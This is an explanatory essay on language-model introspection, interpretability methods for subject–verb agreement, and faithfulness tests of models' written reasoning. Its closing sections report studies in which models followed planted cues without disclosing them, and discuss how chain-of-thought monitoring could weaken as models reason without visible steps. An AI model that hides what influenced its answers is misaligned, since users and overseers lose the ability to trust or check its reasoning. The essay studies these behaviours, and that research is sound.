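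People's judgements can also differ from their usage, as they did for Jack Greenberg, the Philadelphia builder who rejected "anymore" but used it. Linguists can't read off the probability that Greenberg would say such a sentence, as they can with a language model, so they usually have to treat speakers' judgements as the main evidence of what speakers know. Nobody has given human speakers the near-twin test, and they might not pass it.

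### Later studies and newer models

Song and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and gave them no chance to reason in writing before they answered. A current model could write a few sentences about torn labels and then report that it used "are" every time. Its answer would then depend on its own behaviour, but an outsider who read the same sentences could reach the same conclusion.

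Some evidence from newer models points towards introspection, but one would expect the same evidence from similarity alone. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to predict their own behaviour without written reasoning, for example by naming the fifth word of a reply they had not yet written. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, none of the other models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, was nearly identical to the model being predicted. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which models' answers varied widely, which makes any other model a poor guide.

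Studies that give an outside model more information about another model's behaviour have mostly found that models predict themselves no better than outsiders do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about eight billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about their own behaviour and on data about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behaviour, and their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 read the same records, and its predictions of those models' behaviour correlated at 0.28.

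An outsider may not even need to know anything about the model. In earlier experiments, researchers labelled sentences according to a model's activations and showed the model some labelled examples. The model could then predict the labels of new sentences. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained simple classifiers on only the numbers representing the input words, before any layer had processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the model. The labels largely followed from the sentences themselves, so predicting them required no knowledge of the model's internal state. Grammar questions have the same weakness, because the prompt contains the sentences and the model can judge them afresh.

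None of these 2026 studies repeats the grammar experiment, and outsiders can't easily run it on many leading commercial models. Hu and Levy note that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary word probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Researchers could still repeat the experiment on newer open models, preferably with harder sentences than BLiMP's. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, includes grammar items chosen because current frontier models struggle with them.

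A repeat would also be more informative if researchers made the twins differ deliberately. They could train a copy of a model to write "The labels on the jar is torn", then check whether its answers about that sentence change too. Naphade and colleagues did something similar with Qwen3-8B. They trained it to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words, then asked it what its first word would be, which it had never been asked in training. It became better at naming the right word. But the new question contained the original one, and training had already made the right word likely after the original. The model could therefore have produced that word without knowing what it was going to say.

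## Tracing a grammatical decision inside a network

To continue "The keys to the cabinet", a model must choose between "are" and "is". The subject, "keys", requires "are", but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Hu and Levy used this opening to compare a model's probabilities with its answers to questions. Researchers can also set aside the model's answers and look inside the network for what produced the verb. The decision suits this analysis because it has only two outcomes, and removing the "s" from "keys" should reverse it.

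### Which words affect the verb

Input attribution gives each word in the input a score for how much it affected the output. LIME, a method from 2016, deletes random sets of words, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula with one weight per word. SHAP, from 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among a team's members. It averages the difference a word makes over all the orders in which the words could be added. Both methods need only the model's outputs, so they work on networks whose internals aren't public. But deleting "keys" from "The keys to the cabinet" leaves "The to the cabinet", which rarely occurs in real text, and a model's response to it may reveal little about how the model handles ordinary sentences.

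Integrated gradients, another method from 2017, uses the network's own arithmetic. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, moves to the real input $x$ in small steps, and adds up how steeply the output changes along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output of interest, such as the logarithm of P(are)/P(is), and $x_i$ is one of the numbers that represent the words. A word's score is the sum of the results for all its numbers, and the scores of all the words add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Suppose $F$ rises from −3 to 3 in the first half of the path and then stays level. The slope at the real input is zero, so a method that used only that slope would give every word a score of zero. The integrated gradients scores would still add up to 6.

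The scores depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is "The key to the cabinet", only one word differs, so "keys" receives all 6 points whatever happens inside the network. A blank baseline would probably give some of the points to "cabinet" and even "the". A high score for "keys" also doesn't show how the model used the word. The model could be relying on the subject of the sentence or just on the first noun, which are the same word here.

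### What a probe can read

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To find out whether the activations at "cabinet" still contain the subject's number, a researcher would collect them from many sentences, label each one by whether the subject is singular or plural, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest.

Wang and colleagues used the same approach to find their general signal for grammaticality. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, so that "They allowed this country to be credible" became "They allowed to be credible". For each of six models, they trained a probe on the activations at the last token to tell the originals from the damaged copies. They then tested the probes on sentences that linguists had written or collected, where the mistakes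 are much subtler.

The table gives results for subject–verb agreement. The middle column shows how often each method preferred the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair. The last column shows how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Minimal pairs: string probability, probe | Unpaired sentences: string probability, probe |
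|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 79%, 91% | 60%, 77% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 88%, 88% | 64%, 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82%, 95% | 61%, 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82%, 94% | 61%, 84% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83%, 97% | 60%, 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83%, 95% | 61%, 86% |

The probe's advantage over string probability is largest for unpaired sentences, where string probability performs worse because it also reflects how likely the message is. On minimal pairs involving ellipsis (omitted words), however, string probability does better than the probe in all six models.

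The probe's scores correlated only weakly with string probability, at between 0.23 and 0.31 on the main set of minimal pairs. The probe was also worse than string probability at separating plausible sentences, such as "The actor won the award", from less plausible but equally grammatical ones, such as "The actor won the battle". Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the probe measures something other than probability. A probe trained only on English also transferred to other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, it ranked Japanese sentences correctly 70% of the time, compared with 59% for string probability.

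An even simpler probe gives similar results. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) averaged the activations for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They classified a new sentence by which way its activations pointed along that direction. This separated the two kinds of sentence in 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion weights, and a direction found with one type of mistake often worked for others. At the word just before each mistake, where the sentence is still fine, probes scored within three percentage points of probes trained on scrambled labels, as they should if they respond to the mistake itself.

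These studies make it hard to argue that likelihood is the only information models have. But a probe reads activations without changing them, so its success can't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Activations also contain much information that doesn't affect the verb. Even if a probe at "cabinet" read the subject's number perfectly, the network might choose "are" on some other basis.

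### Copying activations from one run to another

Researchers can test whether the network uses a piece of information by changing that information. They run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save its activations. Then they run it on "The key to the cabinet", replace the activations at one place in the network with the saved ones, and let the calculation continue. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the activations at that place carried information that determines the verb form.

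The result is usually a matter of degree. Let $D$ be the model's preference for "are", measured as $\log\big(P(\text{are})/P(\text{is})\big)$. The fraction of the preference that the copied activations restore is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{copied}} - D_{\text{key}}}{D_{\text{keys}} - D_{\text{key}}}$$

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.40 and "is" 0.02. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm, $D_{\text{keys}}$, is about 3.00. After "The key to the cabinet" the probabilities are reversed, so $D_{\text{key}}$ is −3.00. With the copied activations in place, "are" gets 0.20 and "is" 0.05, so $D_{\text{copied}}$ is the logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The fraction restored is (1.39 + 3.00)/6.00, or 73%.

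Another test removes information instead of supplying it, by replacing the activations at one place with their average over many sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones. If the preference for "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" falls from 3.00 to 0.60, the model has lost 80% of it. The two tests can give different results, because a place that can determine the verb on its own may not be needed if another part of the network does the same job.

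In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used a refined version of copying to test whether sentences that look quite different share a structure. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" (the filler) stands for the missing object of "liked" (the gap). Linguists have long thought that questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked" share this structure.

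Instead of copying whole activations, Boguraev and colleagues copied their value along a single direction:

$$b + \big(s \cdot a - b \cdot a\big)\,a$$

Here $s$ holds the activations from a sentence with a gap, $b$ holds those from a sentence without one, and $a$ is the direction, a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. If $b$ is (2, 5), $s$ is (−1, 4) and $a$ is (1, 0), the result is (−1, 5). The first number comes from the sentence with the gap and the second is unchanged. In a real network, a computer searches for the direction that best changes the model's prediction. For "I know that the man liked", the prediction should change from "him" to a full stop, as if the object had already appeared.

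A search like this could find a direction that works only for the sentences it was trained on, so it matters whether the direction transfers to other constructions. The researchers studied seven constructions, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They found directions with six of the constructions, then tested them on the seventh and on two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement, which links two words across a similar distance but involves no gap. The other had the same two continuations, a full stop and "him", after verbs like "ran" and "liked". In single-clause sentences, the directions affected new filler–gap constructions significantly more than either control at every position tested.

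The models' version of the structure is less tidy than the linguists'. Transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person ("who") and the other about a thing ("what"), even within a single construction, although this difference plays no role in standard accounts of the grammar. Rare constructions tended to depend on directions learned from common ones. Directions found in single-clause sentences transferred poorly to sentences with two clauses. Boguraev and colleagues point out that human grammar may be just as fuzzy, so these irregularities don't necessarily mean that the models only approximate what people do.

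### The parts that choose "are"

A circuit is a set of parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for agreement in Pythia-1b, an open research model with about a billion weights. They tested it mostly on template sentences such as "The guard near the doctors", which pose the same problem as the keys and the cabinet.

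They first used an attribution method to score the network's neurons. A neuron, in this sense, is one of the numbers that an MLP module computes before it produces its output, and Pythia-1b has about 131,000 of them. The researchers treated a high score as a hypothesis, tested it by intervening, and removed neurons that made little difference. They ended up with 18 neurons and one attention head, a subunit of an attention module. In the keys sentence, the parts would work like this:

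| Part | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 | "keys" | Respond strongly to plural nouns |
| One attention head in layer 13 | From "keys" to "cabinet" | Carries the number of the subject to the place where the model predicts the verb |
| Three neurons in layer 14 | "cabinet" | Favour the correct form of the verb |
| Five neurons in layers 14 and 15 | "cabinet" | Favour the wrong form |

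The first ten neurons are easy to interpret. One of them averaged 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that weren't nouns. So the circuit detects plurals, and these neurons respond to singular nouns much as they do to adverbs.

Yao and colleagues then intervened on the whole circuit. The model's average preference for the correct verb form was 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages cut it to 0.76, a loss of 78%. Copying in activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number changed it to −2.29, 83% of the way to a complete reversal. The results were similar on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The walls of the nave are", at 73% and 82%. The researchers also left the circuit alone and replaced the activations of the other neurons in the same layers and positions with those from sentences of the opposite number. The preference barely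 changed, from 3.48 to 3.54.

These are strong results, but the circuit isn't the whole mechanism, and Yao and colleagues don't claim it is. A second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They left out the first layer because averaging its activations damaged the model's predictions generally, and they think the model may first work out number there. The circuit also failed when they put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". None of the listed parts accounts for how the attention head finds "keys" and not "cabinet", which is arguably the most grammatical part of the task.

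The study also followed the model through training. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1b got 99% of the test pairs right. At that stage, about 555 neurons at the subject were needed to account for half of the effect, and the information travelled mainly through two attention heads in layer 15. By the end of training, about 31 neurons were enough, the information travelled mainly through the head in layer 13, and accuracy had fallen slightly to 95%. Someone who saw only the model's sentences would have had little reason to suspect a change. This is a problem for any explanation based on behaviour alone, including one a model gives after reading its own output.

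Bigger models need more neurons for the same task, but still not many. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found agreement circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured each circuit's "faithfulness", meaning how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced with averages. This measure is unrelated to self-reports. With about 200 neurons, nearly all of the behaviour remained, and it nearly vanished when the circuit itself was replaced with averages.

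### Sparse features and the return to neurons

Until recently, most researchers would have advised against using neurons as the units of an explanation, because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept with a combination of neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several concepts.

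Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. They hoped each feature would stand for one thing, such as a plural subject. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted many interpretable features from a small model this way, and other researchers have since used sparse features to build agreement circuits with fewer than 250 parts. However, Arora and colleagues point out that the features only approximate the original activations. Some of what the network does ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret.

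In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field, Cammarata included, misread it. Cammarata splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activations, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied.

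On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one concept and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether the neuron has one function or two is partly a matter of definition. Cammarata says the percentages are a rough guide and depend on the threshold, including how many weak responses one counts.

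*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, supports the argument using a different standard, which considers what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for questions about a password-cracking program and about the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Part 2* reports that using neurons to steer a model's behaviour works about as well as using trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on examples.

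An explanation can be long even when its parts can be labelled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter for any given word. To check this, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so the largest model still needed many more neurons per token.

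This is compatible with an agreement circuit of 18 neurons, because that circuit explains only why the model wrote "are" instead of "is". It doesn't explain why the model wrote a verb at all, or why it chose "are" over "were". Keeping all the predictions intact requires the neurons behind every such choice. An explanation can therefore be short if the question is narrow. The late-2026 findings mainly make it more likely that its parts will have meaningful names.

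### Turning activations into sentences

Even with good names, a list of neurons is hard to read, so some researchers train models to describe activations in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher could give it the activations at "cabinet" and ask whether the subject is plural. The researchers train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said or which words came just before, and then test it on very different tasks.

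A natural language autoencoder, a design that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, doesn't need known answers. It consists of two copies of the model under study, each trained for a new job. The first, the verbaliser, turns a set of activations into a short description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. A good description is one that allows an accurate reconstruction. Researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

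$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ stands for the real activations, $\hat h$ for the rebuilt ones and $\bar h$ for the average activations. If the average squared error is 15 and the activations have a variance of 50, the score is 0.70.

A description can score highly and still contain false statements. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these descriptions make checkably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that more training doesn't make such claims less common. If the verbaliser wrote that the text was about the keys to a wardrobe instead of a cabinet, the reconstructor might still get close to the right activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training also never requires a description to rule out other possible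 activations. For example, "A noun phrase about household objects" would fit both "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet".

Yao and colleagues found that almost all the information about number passed through a single direction in the output of the attention head they studied. If number also takes up only a small part of the activations as a whole, a description could leave it out and still score well, even though the verb form depends on it.

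Researchers therefore need other checks. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the descriptions reveal known properties of a text that the model can't or won't state when asked, such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. These checks are also worth repeating after further training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained further on a particular model's activations could develop blind spots for particular concepts, although this training might be expected to make them better at reading that model.

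The best check on a causal claim would be an intervention. Suppose the verbaliser writes "plural subject, verb comes next". A researcher could change "plural" to "singular", have the reconstructor turn the edited description into activations, and put those into the network. If the model then wrote "is", the word "plural" would correspond to something that affects the verb. Without this test, a fluent description of the activations is only a rationale.

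### Tested causes and recognisable reasons

An English speaker asked why they said "The keys to the cabinet are" might answer "because it's the keys that are on the table". Unlike the reason in this answer, the circuit is a cause that researchers have tested by altering it. When they changed the activity of 18 neurons and one attention head, the verb preference changed by roughly the amount they could measure for the whole route.

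But such accounts cover very little. Agreement is one of the simplest and most studied parts of English grammar, Pythia-1b is tiny by current standards, and a single adverb made the circuit fail. Building it also took human judgement at several points, and Yao and colleagues say they don't yet have a general procedure for other tasks. No comparable account exists for the choice between "a" and "the" before "alleged Remainer bias", where even people disagree. The account of agreement is also incomplete, since about a fifth of the preference remains without the circuit.

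The account also leaves out much of what people want from a reason. A speaker would recognise that "keys" is plural, and the ten plural-detecting neurons correspond to that quite well, but the five neurons that favour the wrong verb do not correspond to anything a speaker would say. More importantly, a reason is supposed to show why "are" is right. People and models both sometimes write "The key to the cabinets are", and a researcher could trace that verb through the network in the same way, but the resulting list of neurons would not show that it is a mistake.

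The rules that Green and Hecht's pupils stated may have played no part in their corrections. Experimenters can change "keys" to "key" and see whether a speaker switches to "is". If so, that supports the claim that the number of the subject matters, which is about as much as input attribution can establish for a model. It doesn't show whether the speaker applied a rule or went by ear, and experimenters can't replace the activity of chosen neurons in a speaker with an average, as they can in a model.

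Researchers can compare a model's explanation of its own choice with the mechanism that produced it, as Anthropic did when it compared a circuit for addition with the model's account of its arithmetic. If researchers identified an agreement circuit in a model that can hold a conversation, they could test whether the model's stated reasons are grounded in that circuit. They could switch off its plural detectors so that it writes "The keys to the cabinet is", then see whether the reason it gives for the verb also changes.

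## Testing the reasons that models write

Language models can write grammar explanations good enough to improve a model's judgements. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Explain-then-Process*, using minimal pairs in English, Chinese and Russian, mostly from constructions that GPT-4o had found difficult. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1 the name of a construction and some sample pairs, and asked for an explanation of about 250 words that a beginner could follow, without full example sentences. Then they put the explanation before each test pair and asked five models which sentence was more acceptable.

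The table gives average accuracy on the English pairs for four of the models, using o1's explanations.

| Model | Question alone | With step-by-step reasoning | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.9% | 62.7% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 61.2% | 72.0% | 67.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 84.9% | 89.7% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 80.3% | 92.2% | 95.2% |

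Across the three languages, explanations alone raised the average accuracy of the three smaller models from 75.0% to 84.8%, and that of the two larger ones from 88.0% to 95.2%. One of the biggest gains was on Chinese questions that offer a choice, such as "tea or coffee?". In these questions, the word *haishi* can't appear with the question particle *ma*. GPT-3.5 picked the right sentence in only 18.7% of the pairs that test this rule, far below chance, and reasoning step by step didn't help. Given Sonnet's explanation, it picked the right sentence in every pair.

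GPT-4o's score depended on the content of the explanation. It scored 90.2% on the English pairs with the relevant explanation and 75.8% with one about an unrelated construction. When the researchers gave it the explanations for all the English constructions at once and left it to find the one that applied, it scored only 77.8%. Ayliff's students had similar trouble picking the right rule from a list of 50.

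The model that wrote the explanations had seen sample pairs marked good and bad, so it wasn't relying on its own knowledge alone. Three marked pairs with no explanation helped the larger models more than the explanations did, taking GPT-4o to 94.5% and Sonnet to 97.3% in English. For these models, some of the benefit may therefore come from learning which difference to look for. Still, the explanations were clearly informative, and Hong found ChatGPT's diagnoses of Turkish students' article mistakes largely accurate.

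### Correct rules and faithful reasons

Scheinberg and colleagues begin with a pair that Sonnet got wrong:

- Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes.
- A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes.

The first sentence is acceptable, but the second isn't, because "ever" has to fall within the scope of a word like "only", and there "only" applies just to Danielle. When Sonnet reasoned step by step, it paraphrased both sentences, labelled both grammatical and chose the second as clearer. When given a grammar explanation, it cited the position of "only" and chose the first.

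Sonnet's original reasoning was wrong about English, but it may have accurately described how Sonnet made the mistake. The researchers suspect that paraphrasing the sentences hid the position of "only". Conversely, a model can state the correct rule after reaching its verdict in some other way. Sonnet's accuracy on the English pairs rose from 79.8% to 90.3% after it read its own explanations, which suggests that its judgements hadn't fully followed the rules it could state. Its explanations could also mislead it. On pairs involving ellipsis, Sonnet scored 88.0% when it reasoned without an explanation and 62.0% with its own.

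A learner who asks what is wrong with the second popsicle sentence needs the rule, and doesn't care how the model found the mistake. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, similarly points out that someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula mainly needs to know what the formula does. Sarkar proposes calling models' explanations of their own output "exoplanations", arguing that they come from another run of the model and so can't reflect the process behind the first output. Like Herrewijnen and colleagues' conclusion, this is too strong, because attention can carry information forward from the first output to the explanation.

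But Sarkar is right that confusing the two kinds of explanation can do harm. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the cases were real and were in legal databases.

### Adding a cue that changes the answer

To test whether a written reason is faithful, researchers often introduce an influence and see whether the explanation mentions it, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with shoppers. With a model, they can also ask the same question with and without the influence, so they don't have to rely on group averages.

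Suppose a model correctly prefers "The labels on the jar are torn" to "The labels on the jar is torn". A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor of linguistics prefers "is". The model switches to "is" because of the professor's preference, but explains only that the verb should agree with "jar".

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using difficult reasoning problems. They added cues such as a suggested answer, or worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but that the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention the cues. Those models reasoned in writing only when prompted to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

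In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When further training made a model exploit cues more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

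Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue, then again with each of six cues that all pointed to the same wrong answer. The measure was

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the cued answer that acknowledge the cue}}{\text{all switches to the cued answer}}$$

The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the difference may come from more explicit cues, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

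Even within Young's study, the results depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other method searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Cue | Switches | Disclosure: Claude's verdict | Disclosure: word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
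| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models disclose social pressure least and rule-breaking most. Claude's verdicts fit this conclusion, but under the word search the professor's opinion has the highest rate. A model that writes "The professor says B, but let me check" passes the word search whether or not its later reasoning depends on the professor, so the two columns partly measure different things.

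Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the cue. Small changes to a prompt can make an uncertain model change its answer, and a random switch to one of the other three options would land on the target a third of the time. Young's sixth cue added no text and only moved the target to position A, but 186 switches still followed. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were accidental and none of them mentioned the cue, the disclosure rate for the rest would be about 50%. This is a rough guess, because position can also influence a model's answer.

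*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. In the jar example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write an argument for treating "jar" as the subject, and that argument might then lead it to choose "is". The reasoning would be a true account of the last step, like a shopper's remark that the right-hand stockings looked finer. Conversely, a model might mention the professor without relying on the opinion. These are good reasons not to equate disclosure with faithfulness. But an accurate account of the last step isn't enough for someone deciding whether to trust the answer, who would also want to know about the professor.

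A user who sees only the final answer may learn even less. In a rough word search, Young found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so they had little occasion to mention anything else in a short reply.

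### How a model added 36 and 59

A cue test can show that an explanation leaves something out, but it doesn't show how the network reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compares an explanation with the computation more directly, by tracing the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

The model used two main paths in parallel. One estimated the total at around 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

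When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote out the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This correctly explains why the sum is 95, but the traced computation didn't follow these steps. Both methods use the last digits of the two numbers. The clearest difference is that the network used an estimate of the whole sum instead of carrying the 1.

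Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance. A model's textbook account of adjective order could also come from explanations people had written. To show that the arithmetic explanation was ungrounded as well as unfaithful, researchers would need to alter one of the two paths and see whether the model still described carrying the 1.

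This example covers only one kind of sum in one model, and the tracing method only approximates the network. The model also did the addition without written working. If it had written out the columns and carried the 1 before answering, those steps might have been part of how it reached the answer.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

Someone who believed that Haiku carried the 1 would still correctly predict its answer to 36 + 58. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which judges explanations by their value for prediction, an observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to an altered version, first without the model's explanation and then with it. If the observer is right a fraction $a_0$ of the time without the explanation and $a_1$ with it, the gain is

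$$G = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

An observer who improves from 80% to 85%, for example, has a gain of 25%, because the explanation removed a quarter of the errors.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models would behave. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were badly misleading.

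A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of its answers by other models, even stronger ones. The study presents this as evidence of self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson similarly compared participants with observers, and the models do better than most of their participants. But, as with Song and colleagues' grammar questions, the advantage could come from similarity alone. Unless explanations from a nearly identical model prove less useful, the result shows that self-explanations are informative, but not that the model has observed anything about itself.

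Someone using a model to correct essays may only need its explanations to predict its other corrections. If the model writes that it marks "The key to the cabinets are" as wrong because "key" is singular, the user can expect it to accept "The keys to the cabinets are". If it does, the explanation is useful, whether or not it describes what happened inside the network.

### Reasoning that the answer depends on

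Reasoning can affect a model's answer only if the model writes it before the answer. In Scheinberg and colleagues' experiment, adding a relevant explanation improved the models' verdicts more than adding an irrelevant one did. A model's own reasoning can influence its verdict in the same way, because everything the model has written so far becomes part of its input.

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, as a person might when multiplying 3,847 by 562 on paper. The text is then part of the computation and not just a report on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, because of this limit, long chains of reasoning have to pass through the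 written text.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without half its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half. According to Young, the results varied substantially from task to task, so a model may depend on its written steps for some kinds of problems and hardly use them for others.

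Even reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer can be incomplete. A model may write out a long calculation without mentioning that a professor's opinion influenced one step. But incomplete reasoning can still reveal a lot. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that checking models' reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than checking only their actions and outputs.

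### Hard problems without visible reasoning

Newer models can do more without writing anything down, which weakens the argument that difficult reasoning has to be visible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Both abilities affect how much an observer can learn from that reasoning.

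The ability to solve problems without written reasoning improved as models got better at predicting text. Researchers measure text prediction by perplexity, where lower is better:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of the $N$ tokens in a text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers routinely work to lower perplexity, so they may be unintentionally making written reasoning less necessary. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this connection and calls on all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models.

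OpenAI also found that some changes to a network's design improve its reasoning without written steps. One such design, the looped transformer, passes activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, which allows more steps in sequence. draganover mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this design. Korbak and colleagues' argument applies less well to looped transformers, because the fixed number of layers no longer limits the steps in sequence so tightly.

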